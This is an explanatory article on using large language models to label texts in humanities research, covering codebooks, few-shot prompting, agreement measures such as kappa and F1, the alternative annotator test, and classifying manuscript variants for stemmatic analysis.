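# Large language models as classifiers in textual scholarship: reliability, written justifications and the limits of few-shot prompting

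## How a language model is used to label texts

Text classification means sorting texts into categories fixed in advance. Humanities scholars do this often, such as when they assign poems to forms and folktales to types, or separate a scribe's spelling slips from changes of substance. The category a text receives is its label. *On Classification with Large Language Models in Cultural Analytics* (Bamman, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes classification as a function that takes a text and returns a choice from a closed list. Some lists come from long tradition, as with poetic forms, while researchers draw up others for a single project. In both cases, people choose the categories, and the labels carry no information about anything that falls between them.

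Scholars can use classification to probe a category. In a study that Bamman and colleagues discuss, Long and So trained a program to tell haiku from other poems, then looked at the poems it had misclassified to see where the boundary of the form is loose. Scholars can also use classification more simply, to repeat a human judgment over more text than people could read, and large language models have made this much easier. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It also responds to written instructions, so a scholar can give it much the same directions that a research assistant would have received.

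Textual scholars also use language models for tasks other than classification. *When it was 2024* (Pollin, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) lists eight areas of application in scholarly editing, one of which covers transcription, layout analysis and markup. Transcription, translation and the restoration of damaged text produce new text of no fixed length, which an editor checks against a page image, an original or the gap in an inscription. In classification, by contrast, the model chooses from a fixed list of answers. Transcription can still affect classification, since a misread letter can turn up later as a "variant" that somebody has to classify.

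### Three labelling problems

Handwritten copies of a work rarely agree word for word. Editors call the different wordings at one place variant readings and record them in a critical apparatus, the part of an edition that shows which manuscript has which reading. The type of change matters when reconstructing how the copies descend from one another. Many scribes could have made the same spelling change independently, whereas a substantial rewriting probably happened once, so the manuscripts that share it are probably related. Sorting the changes by hand is slow. The documentation of Rdgai, a program that passes variant readings to a language model, mentions many thousands of them, and Pursuit's *Scientific tools are tracing the evolution of ancient biblical manuscripts* gives an estimate of half a million variants in the New Testament tradition.

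Anthropologists who compare rituals across cultures may want to know whether the participants danced in unison, and they have to look for the answer in a fieldworker's description, which may not contain one. Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, worked with 567 ritual descriptions from 73 cultures. The median description was 653 words long and the longest was 8,924. Their larger dataset covered 115 features of each ritual, or about 65,000 decisions, nearly all made by a single expert.

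The third problem is to say whether a passage alludes to Homer. Sometimes this is easy, as when the Greek novelist Chariton uses a whole line from the *Odyssey* to describe a girl's reaction to the news of her wedding. But Dennis MacDonald, a New Testament scholar, has argued that the evangelists imitated Homer too, and that the risen Jesus walking unrecognised with two followers to Emmaus may recall Odysseus testing his aged father before revealing himself. Reviewing MacDonald's work in *Gospel Writers and Classical Poets*, Perkins (2023) objects that such adaptations, unlike the gospels' borrowings from the Greek Old Testament, "leave no definitive linguistic tracks".

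An intertextual link is a quotation, allusion or echo that ties one text to another. To find one by hand, a reader must already know both texts. Schelb, Wittweiler and colleagues (2026) note that scholars relied for centuries on memory and on collating parallel passages. Their *Loci Similes*, a collection of such links in Latin literature, has about 85,000 passages by three later authors to compare with 91,000 by eleven earlier ones. That makes 7.7 billion possible pairs, too many even for a computer to classify one by one.

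### Unit, codebook and prompt

A labelling project starts with choosing the unit, the stretch of text that will receive one label. For manuscript variants, the unit is a pair of readings at the same place, and for the Latin links it is a pair of passages, each about a sentence long. The choice is less obvious in other cases. Karjus (2026) observes in *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* that a stance may emerge only over several sentences and a relation between two characters over a whole scene, but that including irrelevant text in a unit can mislead both people and machines.

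The codebook comes next. It contains the written definitions and rules that determine which category a unit belongs to. Rdgai's *Preparation* page includes one for an Arabic text with four categories: changes of spelling, changes to a single minor word, changes to a single major word, and changes to several words. Most of it covers borderline cases. Conjunctions, pronouns, prepositions and particles are minor words. A verb that changes tense or person also counts as a minor change because its root stays the same, even if the sense of the line shifts considerably. Two minor changes still count as a minor change if they affect the same word, but belong under "several words" if they affect different words. Another editor could reasonably have chosen different rules.

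The ritual codebook is briefer. It defines synchronous singing, for instance, as "two or more people singing the same melody and rhythm in unison", coded 0 for absent and 1 for present. Karjus recommends that a codebook also state what evidence an annotator may use and how to record doubt, and that it use separate labels for separate things. A reviewer may praise a novel's style and condemn its politics, and a single positive-or-negative label would not record both judgements. Codebooks are often not published. The replications in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) first had to reconstruct codebooks from the published articles, because most of the original studies had not released theirs.

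The codebook then goes into a prompt, the text that the model receives. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) puts the standing instructions in one part of the prompt and the unit to be labelled in another. Zero-shot prompting gives the model instructions and text but no labelled examples. Goodall and colleagues' basic prompt was zero-shot. It gave the name of the ritual, one feature with its definition, the permitted answers and the excerpt, and told the model to return only a number.

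Few-shot prompting adds a few examples with their correct labels to the prompt, sometimes with a reason for each label. Bamman and colleagues used ten examples; Rdgai includes up to ten per category by default. The examples are part of the text the model continues from and do not change the model itself, so they must be sent again with every request. Karjus advises using a separate request for each unit so that one decision cannot influence the next, and therefore considers ordinary chat windows, which keep earlier messages, poorly suited to the task.

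### From the next token to a label

Nothing in this procedure gives the model a special faculty for classifying. It works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Fang and colleagues write the calculation as

P(next token is tᵢ, given the input) = exp(wᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

Here h is a long list of numbers that the model computes from the input, and wᵢ is a list of the same length that it learned in training for token i. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the token's score. The exponentials make every score positive, and dividing by their sum over all tokens turns the scores into probabilities. This is logistic regression extended from two outcomes to a whole vocabulary.

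If the prompt ends by asking for 0 or 1, a capable model will put nearly all the probability on those two tokens, perhaps 0.7 on "1" and 0.3 on "0". The token the model outputs is the label. The 0.7 is the probability that the text continues with "1", which may differ from the probability that the ritual included singing. Fang and colleagues warn that the most likely continuation may be the wrong label.

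This also explains why the same input can produce different outputs. Many systems draw the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the model would label the excerpt in the example "1" in about seven runs out of ten. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero the model should always return the most likely token, though Fang and colleagues note that outputs can still differ slightly, for instance because of how a provider's servers schedule the work. Providers may also change a model without notice, so the same prompt may give different labels a few months later.

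Some researchers make use of this variation. Goodall and colleagues ran one of their prompts ten times on each of four open models, including DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and kept the most common answer. When more than 90 percent of the runs agreed, the label matched the expert's 81 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent when half or fewer agreed. For the smallest model, Llama 3.2, consistency was unrelated to correctness. Consistency is a weak guide in any case. About 84 percent of the expert labels recorded a feature as absent, so always answering "absent" would have matched them about as often as the most consistent runs did.

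Without a required format, a model may answer "two", or "this conversation scores a 2", or write three paragraphs before giving the label. Researchers therefore often require a fixed format with one field for the label and, optionally, another for a justification, the free text that the model writes in support of its label. Rdgai stores both in the edition file and, according to its *Classification* page, marks them as coming from the program. The model produces a justification token by token, as it does a label, and even a convincing justification may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not accurately describe what led the model to its answer.

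### Training a classifier instead

The older way to automate labelling is to train a classifier by adjusting a model's parameters on labelled examples until its outputs fit the labels. Training a model that has already learned from general text is called fine-tuning. Training usually requires more labelled examples than prompting does. In the ten tasks that Bamman and colleagues assembled, the training sets ranged from 197 passages, for judging whether a sentence presents machines as living things, to 4,191, for telling narrative from other prose.

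Some training methods reduce the number of hand-labelled examples needed. In *Learning Word-Level Explanations of Text Reuse in Latin Literature with Little Annotation*, Schelb, Wittweiler and Revellio (2026) wanted to label every word of a borrowed passage to show whether the later author had copied it, inflected it differently or replaced it. Labelling at that level is laborious because an annotator must decide on each word of both passages. They first trained a small model on artificial pairs, made by applying known changes to Latin text. They then simulated a procedure in which a person corrects the real pairs on which the model's predictions are least certain. With 200 corrected pairs, the model did as well as one trained on all the annotated pairs.

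### Expert labels and the final count

Whichever method produced the labels, researchers need to check them, usually by comparing them with expert labels on a held-out set. These are items kept out of the prompt and out of any revision of the codebook. If test items appear among the examples, the agreement looks better than it is. By default, the procedure on Rdgai's *Validation* page makes half of an editor's labels available as examples and tests the model on the other half. Fang and colleagues also recommend that researchers decide in advance how much agreement their question requires, so that they do not keep adjusting the prompt until the score looks good.

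The expert labels are also judgments. Goodall and colleagues had two people independently code each ritual for six kinds of synchronous behaviour. The coders agreed on 89 percent of labels, but much of that was easy agreement that a feature was absent. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, averaged 0.57. It was 0.92 for singing but only 0.25 for rhythmic movement other than marching or dancing. The coders then discussed their differences and agreed on one label per feature, and the study scored the models' answers against these labels. In the larger dataset, nearly every feature had only one coder, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed.

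For *Loci Similes*, four Latinists decided by consensus whether each new candidate was a real link. They considered how rare the shared words were and how often the expression occurs elsewhere in Latin, but gave most weight to whether the borrowed words brought in some meaning from the source that the later passage lacks on its own. They also left out links from an earlier dataset that they disputed. Leaving these out makes the test cleaner, but a good score is then little evidence of how well a model handles contested cases, which are often the ones scholars most want to settle.

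The distinction between a quotation and an allusion, by contrast, follows a rule set by Schelb, Wittweiler and Revellio. A reference is verbatim if it has two matching dictionary words with at most two other words between them, common words aside. Virgil's *uox faucibus haesit*, "my voice stuck in my throat", becomes *haesit uox faucibus* in a letter of Jerome's, which counts as verbatim despite the new word order. Anyone who applies the rule will get the same answer, but Schelb, Wittweiler and Revellio acknowledge that scholars draw this line in different places.

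Karjus therefore treats a consensus label as a summary of several people's judgments, not a more direct measure of the truth. When a model's label differs from an expert's, the model may be wrong, but the expert may also have made a mistake or the codebook may have a gap. In a search for Homeric influence on the gospels, the result could depend on which expert is chosen. A model that labelled the Emmaus story as Homeric would be right by MacDonald's standards but wrong under a codebook that required shared wording.

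After checking the labels, researchers count them to find, for example, how many spelling changes separate two manuscripts, in what share of rituals people danced together, or how often Jerome drew on Virgil rather than Cicero. Errors that seem tolerable individually can badly distort these totals. Suppose a feature is present in 10 out of 100 texts. A model that finds all ten but wrongly reports the feature in nine others has labelled 91 texts correctly, yet its count is 19, nearly double the true figure.

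## How agreement with experts is measured

Several measures show how closely a model's labels match an expert's, and they can give very different impressions of the same labels. Suppose an editor has sorted 200 variant readings and marked 20 as major word changes. A language model sorts the same readings and marks 30, including 14 of the editor's 20.

| | Editor: major | Editor: not major | Total |
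|---|---|---|---|
| Model: major | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Model: not major | 6 | 164 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The 14 shared marks are true positives (TP). The model also marked 16 readings that the editor did not (false positives, FP) and missed six that the editor did mark (false negatives, FN). The remaining 164 are true negatives (TN). Accuracy is the share of all labels that match:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / N = (14 + 164) / 200 = 0.89

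A program that answers "no" every time does slightly better. It finds none of the major changes, but it matches the editor on the other 180 readings, so its accuracy is 0.90. Always answering "no" gives high accuracy whenever a category is rare, as the interesting categories in the humanities usually are. Most variants are trivial, and most sentences of Jerome do not echo Virgil. If one passage in a hundred contained an allusion, a program that never found any would be 99 percent accurate.

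Precision and recall leave the true negatives out:

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 14 / 30 = 0.47

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 14 / 20 = 0.70

An editor who checks the model's 30 marks will throw out more than half of them, and one who relies on them will overlook six major changes. F1 combines the two figures as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 28 / 50 = 0.56

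F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays near the lower of the two. If the model had marked all 200 readings as major, its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.10. Their ordinary average would be 0.55, but F1 would be only 0.18.

Each category in a task has its own F1. Macro-averaging takes the plain mean over all K categories, so that one with 20 members counts for as much as one with 180:

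macro-F1 = (F1₁ + F1₂ + … + F1_K) / K

*Evaluating human versus machine learning performance in classifying research abstracts*, for instance, averages precision, recall and F1 in this way over the panels to which people and programs assigned the abstracts. In the editor's case, F1 is 0.94 for "not major" but 0.56 for the category the editor cares about. Reporting only the macro-average, a respectable 0.75, would hide the lower score, so the separate scores belong in the report as well.

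Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.89. The expected agreement pₑ is what two annotators would reach if each kept to their own overall rate of "major" labels but assigned them without looking at the text. The editor's rate is 10 percent and the model's is 15 percent, so they would coincide on "major" in 0.10 × 0.15 of cases and on "not major" in 0.90 × 0.85:

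pₑ = 0.015 + 0.765 = 0.78

κ = (0.89 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.50

The model's agreement with the experts is halfway between chance and perfect. For the program that always answers "no", observed and expected agreement are both 0.90, so kappa is 0.

| Measure | Model | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.47 | undefined (no marks) |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0 |
| F1, major changes | 0.56 | 0 |
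| Macro-averaged F1 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0 |

The recall figure is based on only 20 major changes. Its standard 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.48 to 0.85, which is consistent with either a mediocre model or a good one. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends reporting such intervals along with the pattern of disagreements.

Putting more cases of the rare category into the test set can give firmer figures, and Fang and colleagues advise aiming for balance across categories. But precision depends on the proportions of the categories. Given 100 major changes and 100 other readings, the same model with the same error rates would find 70 of the major changes and wrongly mark about nine of the others, so its precision would be 0.89 instead of 0.47. A balanced test set is fine for comparing prompts, but a scholar who wants to know how many marks to trust has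 to work out precision using the proportions in the real corpus.

### Why a kappa and an F1 do not compare

Studies often give human agreement as a kappa and model performance as an F1, which invites readers to set one against the other. The two measures treat true negatives differently. Suppose the editor had dropped 150 of the easy readings that both sides labelled "not major". F1 would still be 0.56, but kappa would fall to 0.15. With 1,800 more such readings instead, F1 would again be 0.56 and kappa would be 0.55. The relation is easier to see with kappa written in terms of the four cells:

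κ = 2(TP × TN − FP × FN) / [(TP + FP)(FP + TN) + (TP + FN)(FN + TN)]

As TN grows and the other cells stay fixed, this expression approaches 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is F1. The comparison is therefore roughly fair when the category is rare, and misleading otherwise. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, defend it for tasks such as marking names in running text, arguing that chance agreement there is effectively zero. Their conclusion is about right, but their reasoning is wrong. If chance agreement were zero, kappa would equal accuracy. Chance agreement actually approaches 1 when the category is rare.

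Kappa can also be low when raw agreement is high. For one language in *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated test questions, three annotators gave each item one of two labels. They were unanimous on 84 percent of items and any two of them agreed 89 percent of the time, yet Fleiss's kappa, a relative of Cohen's for more than two annotators, was 0.25. Another chance-corrected measure, less sensitive to lopsided categories, was 0.88. The low kappa reflects real disagreement about the rarer label. The figures imply that the common label covered about 92 percent of the judgments, and that when one annotator chose the rare label, a second chose it too only about three times in ten. Agreement on the common label was very high, and neither coefficient conveys both facts. *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* adds the objection that with unbalanced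 categories a worse classifier can receive a higher kappa than a better one.

### What a second expert adds

With a single editor, nobody can tell whether the model's 22 departures are mistakes or whether another editor would have made some of them too. Suppose a second editor works independently from the same codebook and marks 24 readings, 15 of which are among the first editor's 20. Kappa between the two editors is 0.64 and F1 is 0.68, compared with 0.50 and 0.56 between the model and the first editor. The model's scores are still lower, but they are much closer to the second editor's than to a perfect score.

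Agreement between the editors also measures how well defined the category is, at least for people with their training and codebook. The coders of ritual descriptions agreed far better about singing than about miscellaneous rhythmic movement, though the same people read the same texts for both. Such movement was harder to define, or the descriptions contained less information about it.

It also helps to know whether annotators disagree with themselves. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) compares how often one person gave the same item the same label on different occasions with how often different people agreed. Self-agreement was higher than agreement between people in all but one of its datasets. An editor who contradicts her own earlier labels may be tired or have no settled rule. If two editors are each consistent but differ from one another, they are probably following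 different rules, and adding a sentence to the codebook might help them agree.

High agreement does not prove that the labels are right, since two editors who learned a language from the same handbook may misparse a verb in the same way. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes the agreement between two annotators, which researchers can observe, from each annotator's accuracy against the true label, which they usually cannot observe.

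### Human agreement as a ceiling

If experts agree only moderately, it seems that a model cannot do better. Fang and colleagues make a milder claim, that researchers should not expect a near-perfect match from a model where human agreement is moderate. The Twitter study's main hypothesis is the stronger claim that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. Its Albanian and Spanish data fit this hypothesis well, since the classifier did barely better than chance but came very close to the annotators' level of agreement.

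Boguslav and Cohen looked for the origin of the claim. They found it in papers by prominent researchers, but none cited a source, and a professional literature search didn't find one either. They also found six papers with 20 systems that scored higher than the agreement between human annotators. In one paper, on detecting deception in material from real trials, the annotators' kappa was between 0.01 and 0.20. Most of the 20 comparisons were between an agreement score and an F1 score, so differences between the measures may explain some of the higher scores.

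The ceiling is not strict, because a program can agree with editors more often than they agree with each other. If 80 percent of qualified editors would call a borderline reading a major change, two editors picked at random will agree on it 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A program that always gives the majority's answer will agree with a randomly picked editor 80 percent of the time.

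Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the same effect in simulations that used the same measure for model-annotator and inter-annotator agreement. Two artificial annotators labelled items at random, with probabilities that depended on a single property of the item. A simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels and then labelled 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, and the annotators' average F1 against each other was 0.58. The corresponding kappas were about 0.35 and 0.16. The result held when the annotators had different thresholds or were more consistent. It reversed when the annotators relied heavily on a second property that was not available to the model.

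That last condition is common in textual scholarship. An editor may judge a reading by the scribe's habits elsewhere in the manuscript, but a model that receives only the two readings lacks that information. Human agreement remains a fair predictor of a model's performance even where it does not limit it. Across Richie and colleagues' runs, the model tended to do better when annotators agreed more (a correlation of 0.48).

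The highest agreement a model can reach depends on how the researcher scores it. Against one randomly chosen expert, the limit is the share of experts who pick the most common label, averaged over the items, while agreement with a consensus label can in principle reach 1. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, tried to estimate the first limit for a collection of texts labelled for emotion, with about 3.4 annotators per text. Depending on the method of estimation, the error that no classifier could avoid was between 26 and 39 percent for seven emotion categories. The estimated share of an existing classifier's errors that were unavoidable ranged from 38 percent to an impossible 103 percent. A two-to-one split among three annotators tells us very little about how a hundred would split. Humanities projects rarely have even three,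 so claims that a model has reached the limit of agreement its material allows will seldom be well supported. A model that agrees with experts more than they agree with each other is not necessarily better than they are, since it may simply give the most conventional answer every time.

### Keeping disagreement as data

Most projects combine several experts' labels into one, by majority vote or discussion. This discards information about their disagreements, and Inoshita reviews a body of research that studies the variation between annotators. Karjus likewise suggests that when experts disagree because of interpretation rather than error, a researcher may learn more from their separate labels than from a majority label.

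One way to do this is to store proportions. If two of three editors call a reading major and one calls it minor, the record becomes 0.67 and 0.33. Researchers can then score the model on the probabilities it assigns, with cross-entropy, where lower is better:

cross-entropy = −Σ p(y) × ln q(y)

Here p(y) is the share of editors who chose label y, and q(y) is the model's probability for it. A model that gives 0.70 to "major" and 0.30 to "minor" scores 0.64. One that gives 0.99 and 0.01 scores 1.54, even though both would output "major" and match the majority.

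Only some disagreements should be preserved, because observed disagreement, as Inoshita points out, includes both real ambiguity and mistakes. If one editor misread the apparatus, she should correct her label. If two editors differ over whether a change of tense is a major change, the codebook needs a rule. But when two scholars who know both texts disagree about whether the Emmaus story recalls Odysseus and his father, forcing a consensus would hide that the question is still open. Later readers can tell these cases apart only if the separate labels are kept.

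Karjus also describes the option of treating experts and language models together as a panel of raters. Statistical models of the type Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979 use the panel's labels to estimate how often each rater errs and how probable each label is for each item. They assume that every item has one true category and that, given that category, the raters err independently. The first assumption suits spelling changes better than allusions. The second is doubtful for language models because, as Karjus notes, even models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

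### The alternative annotator test

None of these measures settles whether a model is good enough to use in place of a person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer. The test compares the model with each human annotator in turn, using the other annotators as the standard.

Suppose three editors, A, B and C, have each labelled the 200 readings. The test first leaves out A. For each reading, the researcher calculates the share of the remaining editors, B and C, who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as A. Whichever of the model and A has the larger share gets a point, and both get one if the shares are equal. Averaging the points over all readings gives two advantage probabilities, ρ(model) and ρ(A).

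Next comes an allowance for cost, written ε. A model's labels are much cheaper than an expert's, so the test permits the model to be somewhat worse. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained assistants and 0.1 for crowd workers. The hypothesis to reject is that the model falls short of A by the allowance or more:

H₀: ρ(model) ≤ ρ(A) − ε

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

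For each of the n readings, d is A's point minus the model's point. Its mean is d̄ and its standard deviation is s. If t is far enough below zero, the model "wins" against A. The researcher then repeats the comparison with B left out and with C left out, and applies a correction for running several related tests at once. The winning rate is

ω = number of humans the model wins against / number of humans

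and the model passes if ω is at least 0.5. With three editors, it must win against two.

In the invented example, the model passes the test even though more than half of its "major" labels are wrong. Suppose all three editors agree on every reading, which is the hardest case for the model. Then ρ(A) is 1.00 and ρ(model) is 0.89. The shortfall of 0.11 is well within the allowance of 0.2, and t is about −4.1. The same holds for B and C, so the model passes with a winning rate of 1. The program that always answers "no" also passes, with a ρ of 0.90.

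Calderon and colleagues acknowledge the problem. In one of their datasets, 89 percent of the consensus ratings for the consistency of a summary were the top score, and a model that gave every summary that score would pass, mainly through ties. Their remedy is to weight each item by the inverse of its majority label's frequency. In the example, each major change then counts ten times and each other reading about 1.1 times. The always-"no" program drops to 0.50 and fails. The model drops to 0.81 and also fails, because its shortfall of 0.19 is too close to the allowance for the test to reject the hypothesis. The unweighted test is therefore close to worthless for the rare categories of textual scholarship.

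The data requirements are demanding for philology, though modest for computer science. Calderon and colleagues ask for at least three annotators and at least 30 items, because the t-test is unsafe with fewer items. In their experiments, 50 to 100 items were usually enough with an allowance of 0.2, and 100 to 150 with 0.1. Each annotator also has to label enough items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators rated only ten pairs each, so the individual tests were too weak for the winning rate to be informative.

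When there is only one specialist, a variant of the test takes that person's labels as the standard and compares the model with non-experts, such as graduate students. Non-experts who label poorly make the model look better, and Calderon and colleagues concede that their procedure cannot fully prevent this. They ask researchers to publish the human labels and the agreement among the annotators, and to use an allowance below 0.1 when that agreement is low.

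The choice of model and prompt matters too. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the test to the grading of students' answers in economics and medicine. At least one combination of model and prompt passed for 90 of the 103 grading criteria, but only 42 percent of all 5,787 combinations tried did. Picking the best of many combinations partly selects for luck, so the final test needs data that weren't used to make the choice.

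*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version that doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement before and after. By default, disagreement may grow by at most 10 percent. If the humans' agreement is 0.60, for example, the mixed panel's may fall by 0.04, to 0.56. On 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 passed in 71 of 201 cases, or in 95 when each used its best prompt. The dataset affected the results more than the model or the prompt did, so a pass on one category is weak evidence of a pass on another.

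Passing the test shows that a model can stand in for a typical member of a particular group of annotators. If the group's labels are close to random, a pass has no value. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and they advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2. The test cannot detect mistakes that the model shares with the annotators. A model can also pass while matching a minority of the annotators poorly. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against all the annotators together, but three of the four failed when Omar and colleagues tested them against the Latinx annotators alone. A pass could similarly hide a model's poor match with a school of interpretation that has few members among the experts.

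Nor does a pass make the totals right, and correcting them takes a separate procedure.

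## Classifying changes between manuscript copies

Editors who sort variant readings by type usually want to know which manuscripts descend from which. They draw these relationships as a stemma, a family tree that joins the surviving copies, or witnesses, through lost ones. Scribes passed on the mistakes in the copy they worked from and added their own, so witnesses that share a mistake probably inherited it. A stemma also helps an editor choose between readings. Jurczak (2026) explains in *Testing stemmata against the evidence* that a reading found in two independent branches is more likely to be original than one found in a single branch.

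The method associated with the nineteenth-century philologist Karl Lachmann groups manuscript copies by shared errors, so the editor must first decide which readings are errors. In 1926 Henri Quentin, a Benedictine monk editing the Latin Bible, grouped copies by all their variants and postponed that decision. Shared readings can show which copies belong together, but not which reading is original. If two copies have "he said" and two have "he answered", they form the same two pairs whichever verb came first.

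Computers can do this kind of grouping quickly. In Pursuit, Robert Turnbull of the University of Melbourne describes an early success. Peter Robinson had spent months working out by hand how about 44 manuscripts of an Old Norse poem were related, and in 1991 he asked on an online bulletin board whether anyone could do the same by computer. Robert O'Hara, a biologist, did it in five minutes with phylogenetic methods, which biologists use to reconstruct evolutionary trees. Scholars have since applied these methods to many other texts, though *On the transmission of texts* (2025) notes that the results remain debated. One weakness, according to the documentation of Turnbull's program Rdgai, is that such analyses have traditionally treated all changes as equivalent.

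### Why the type of change matters

A shared rewriting is better evidence of kinship than a shared spelling, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose two manuscripts share a change that has a probability p of happening on any one line of copying. Inheritance requires one such event and coincidence requires two, so the shared reading favours inheritance by a factor of roughly

p / p² = 1 / p

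A shared spelling change with a probability of one in five favours inheritance by a factor of 5, while a shared rewritten phrase with a probability of one in a thousand favours it by a factor of 1,000. Four such spelling changes, if independent of one another, would favour inheritance by a factor of 5⁴, or 625, which is still less than the one rewritten phrase. A program that used the same probability for both kinds of change would give far too much weight to spelling changes, which are also much more numerous.

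Many editors deal with this by leaving out spelling differences. *Advanced Usage*, part of the documentation for teiphy, a program that prepares editions for phylogenetic software, describes several kinds of reading that an editor may filter out as noise, including equally correct regional spellings. According to Rdgai's documentation, however, filtering can drastically reduce the number of places left to compare, and it is hard to know beforehand which variants are useless. A single agreement with a factor of 5 is weak evidence, but a few hundred such agreements could matter.

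Bayesian phylogenetics offers a way to keep all the variants. It estimates how often each type of change occurs at the same time as it estimates the tree:

P(tree, rates | readings) ∝ P(readings | tree, rates) × P(tree, rates)

The left side is the probability of a particular tree and set of rates, given the readings in the manuscripts. The first term on the right is the probability of those readings if that tree and those rates were correct, and the second contains the researcher's assumptions before seeing the readings. In a simple model, a type of change with rate r has a probability of 1 − e^(−rt) of happening at least once on a branch of length t, so a separate r for each type gives each type its own p. The editor supplies only the type of each change, and the program estimates the rates. If the same spelling appears repeatedly in manuscripts that the rest of the evidence places far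 apart, the program will estimate a high rate for spelling changes, and a shared spelling will then be only weak evidence that two manuscripts are closely related.

Turnbull used separate rates in a 2025 book on an Arabic translation of the Gospels found in 1975 at St Catherine's Monastery in Sinai. He compared it with hundreds of other manuscripts and translations and placed it in the "Caesarean" group, whose existence New Testament scholars dispute. In Pursuit, he writes that modelling the rates separately makes a reconstruction far more accurate, but he does not show the tree that a single rate would have produced. He also does not mention using a language model, so the result cannot be used to judge the quality of automatic labels.

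A test on a text with a known copying history gives some reason for caution about weighting variants unequally. Volunteers copied a Finnish text by hand for a 2007 competition, producing 37 witnesses with 1,208 places of variation, and the organisers recorded who had copied from whom. Jurczak used several methods to build trees from these copies and scored each tree against the true one, with 100 as a perfect match. Parsimony, which looks for the tree with the fewest changes, scored 81.7. Jurczak's own method, which gives every place the same weight whatever the type of variant, scored between 79.1 and 82.3. A method that gives extra weight to readings likely to be telltale shared errors scored only 68.6, although on a real Latin text it recovered as many of the editor's families as parsimony did. The comparison shows that unequal weights are not automatically better, but not whether good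 labels would help, because that method had no labels from an editor. Jurczak also lists equal weighting among the assumptions of his own method that can mislead.

### How the number of pairs grows

The tree is unknown at the start, so any reading at a given place might have given rise to any other. The editor therefore has to classify the change between every two readings, not just between each reading and the printed text. With n readings, each can pair with n − 1 others. Counting this way includes every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

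n(n − 1) / 2

If each pair of readings is classified separately, two readings require one decision, four require six, and ten require 45. An edition with 1,000 places of variation would require 1,000 decisions if every place had two readings, but 10,000 if every place had five.

Some categories depend on the direction of the change, which can add to the editor's work. A spelling change is the same in either direction, but an addition becomes an omission when the direction is reversed. Rdgai lets the editor declare two categories to be inverses, so once she labels the change from A to B an addition, the program records the change from B to A as an omission.

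### Four categories applied to Arabic

Editors who use Rdgai keep their text in TEI XML, a standard markup format for scholarly editions. They write the category definitions at the top of the same file. Turnbull's Arabic codebook depends heavily on the root, the set of consonants, usually three, that an Arabic word shares with its relatives. These invented pairs show how its four categories work:

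| First reading | Second reading | Difference | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| *qālū*, "they said" | the same word without its silent final alif | one letter, no effect on grammar | Spelling |
| *qatala*, "he killed" | *qātala*, "he fought" | same root, different verb form | Single minor word |
| *jāʾa*, "he came" | *atā*, "he came" | different roots | Single major word |
| *qāla*, "he said" | *wa-qāla lahum*, "and he said to them" | small additions to more than one word | Several words |

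In Arabic script, the first two pairs each differ by a single letter, the alif. At the end of a plural verb, the alif is a matter of spelling. Inside *qātala*, it changes the form of the verb, so the change does not count as spelling under Rdgai's definitions, which exclude from that category anything that affects meaning or grammatical function. A model that went by meaning alone would misclassify the second and third pairs. The second is a minor change because the root is the same, even though killing and fighting are quite different, and the third is a major change even though both verbs mean "he came".

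The rule makes sense for building a stemma, where the question is how easily two scribes could have made the same change by accident. Adding one letter is easy, and replacing a word with an unrelated one is usually harder. But the rule fits imperfectly, because scribes who knew two common verbs for "he came" might well have swapped them independently. Turnbull's article in Pursuit mentions synonyms together with spelling at the small end of the scale. The last category, "several words", is also very broad. Two added particles and a missing paragraph would share one estimated rate, although the first could easily happen twice and the second seldom would. An editor could split that category, but each part would then have fewer examples.

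### From manual labels to a validation report

Before the model labels anything, the editor labels some pairs herself. She can do this in a browser, where Rdgai shows a page for each place of variation with a button for each category, or in a spreadsheet that she can share with colleagues. The spreadsheet has a column for the reason behind each label. The prompt then combines the definitions with her examples, by default up to 40 for the four Arabic categories. Most of the opening part of the prompt is the same for every pair, so some providers can store and reuse it instead of reprocessing the examples thousands of times.

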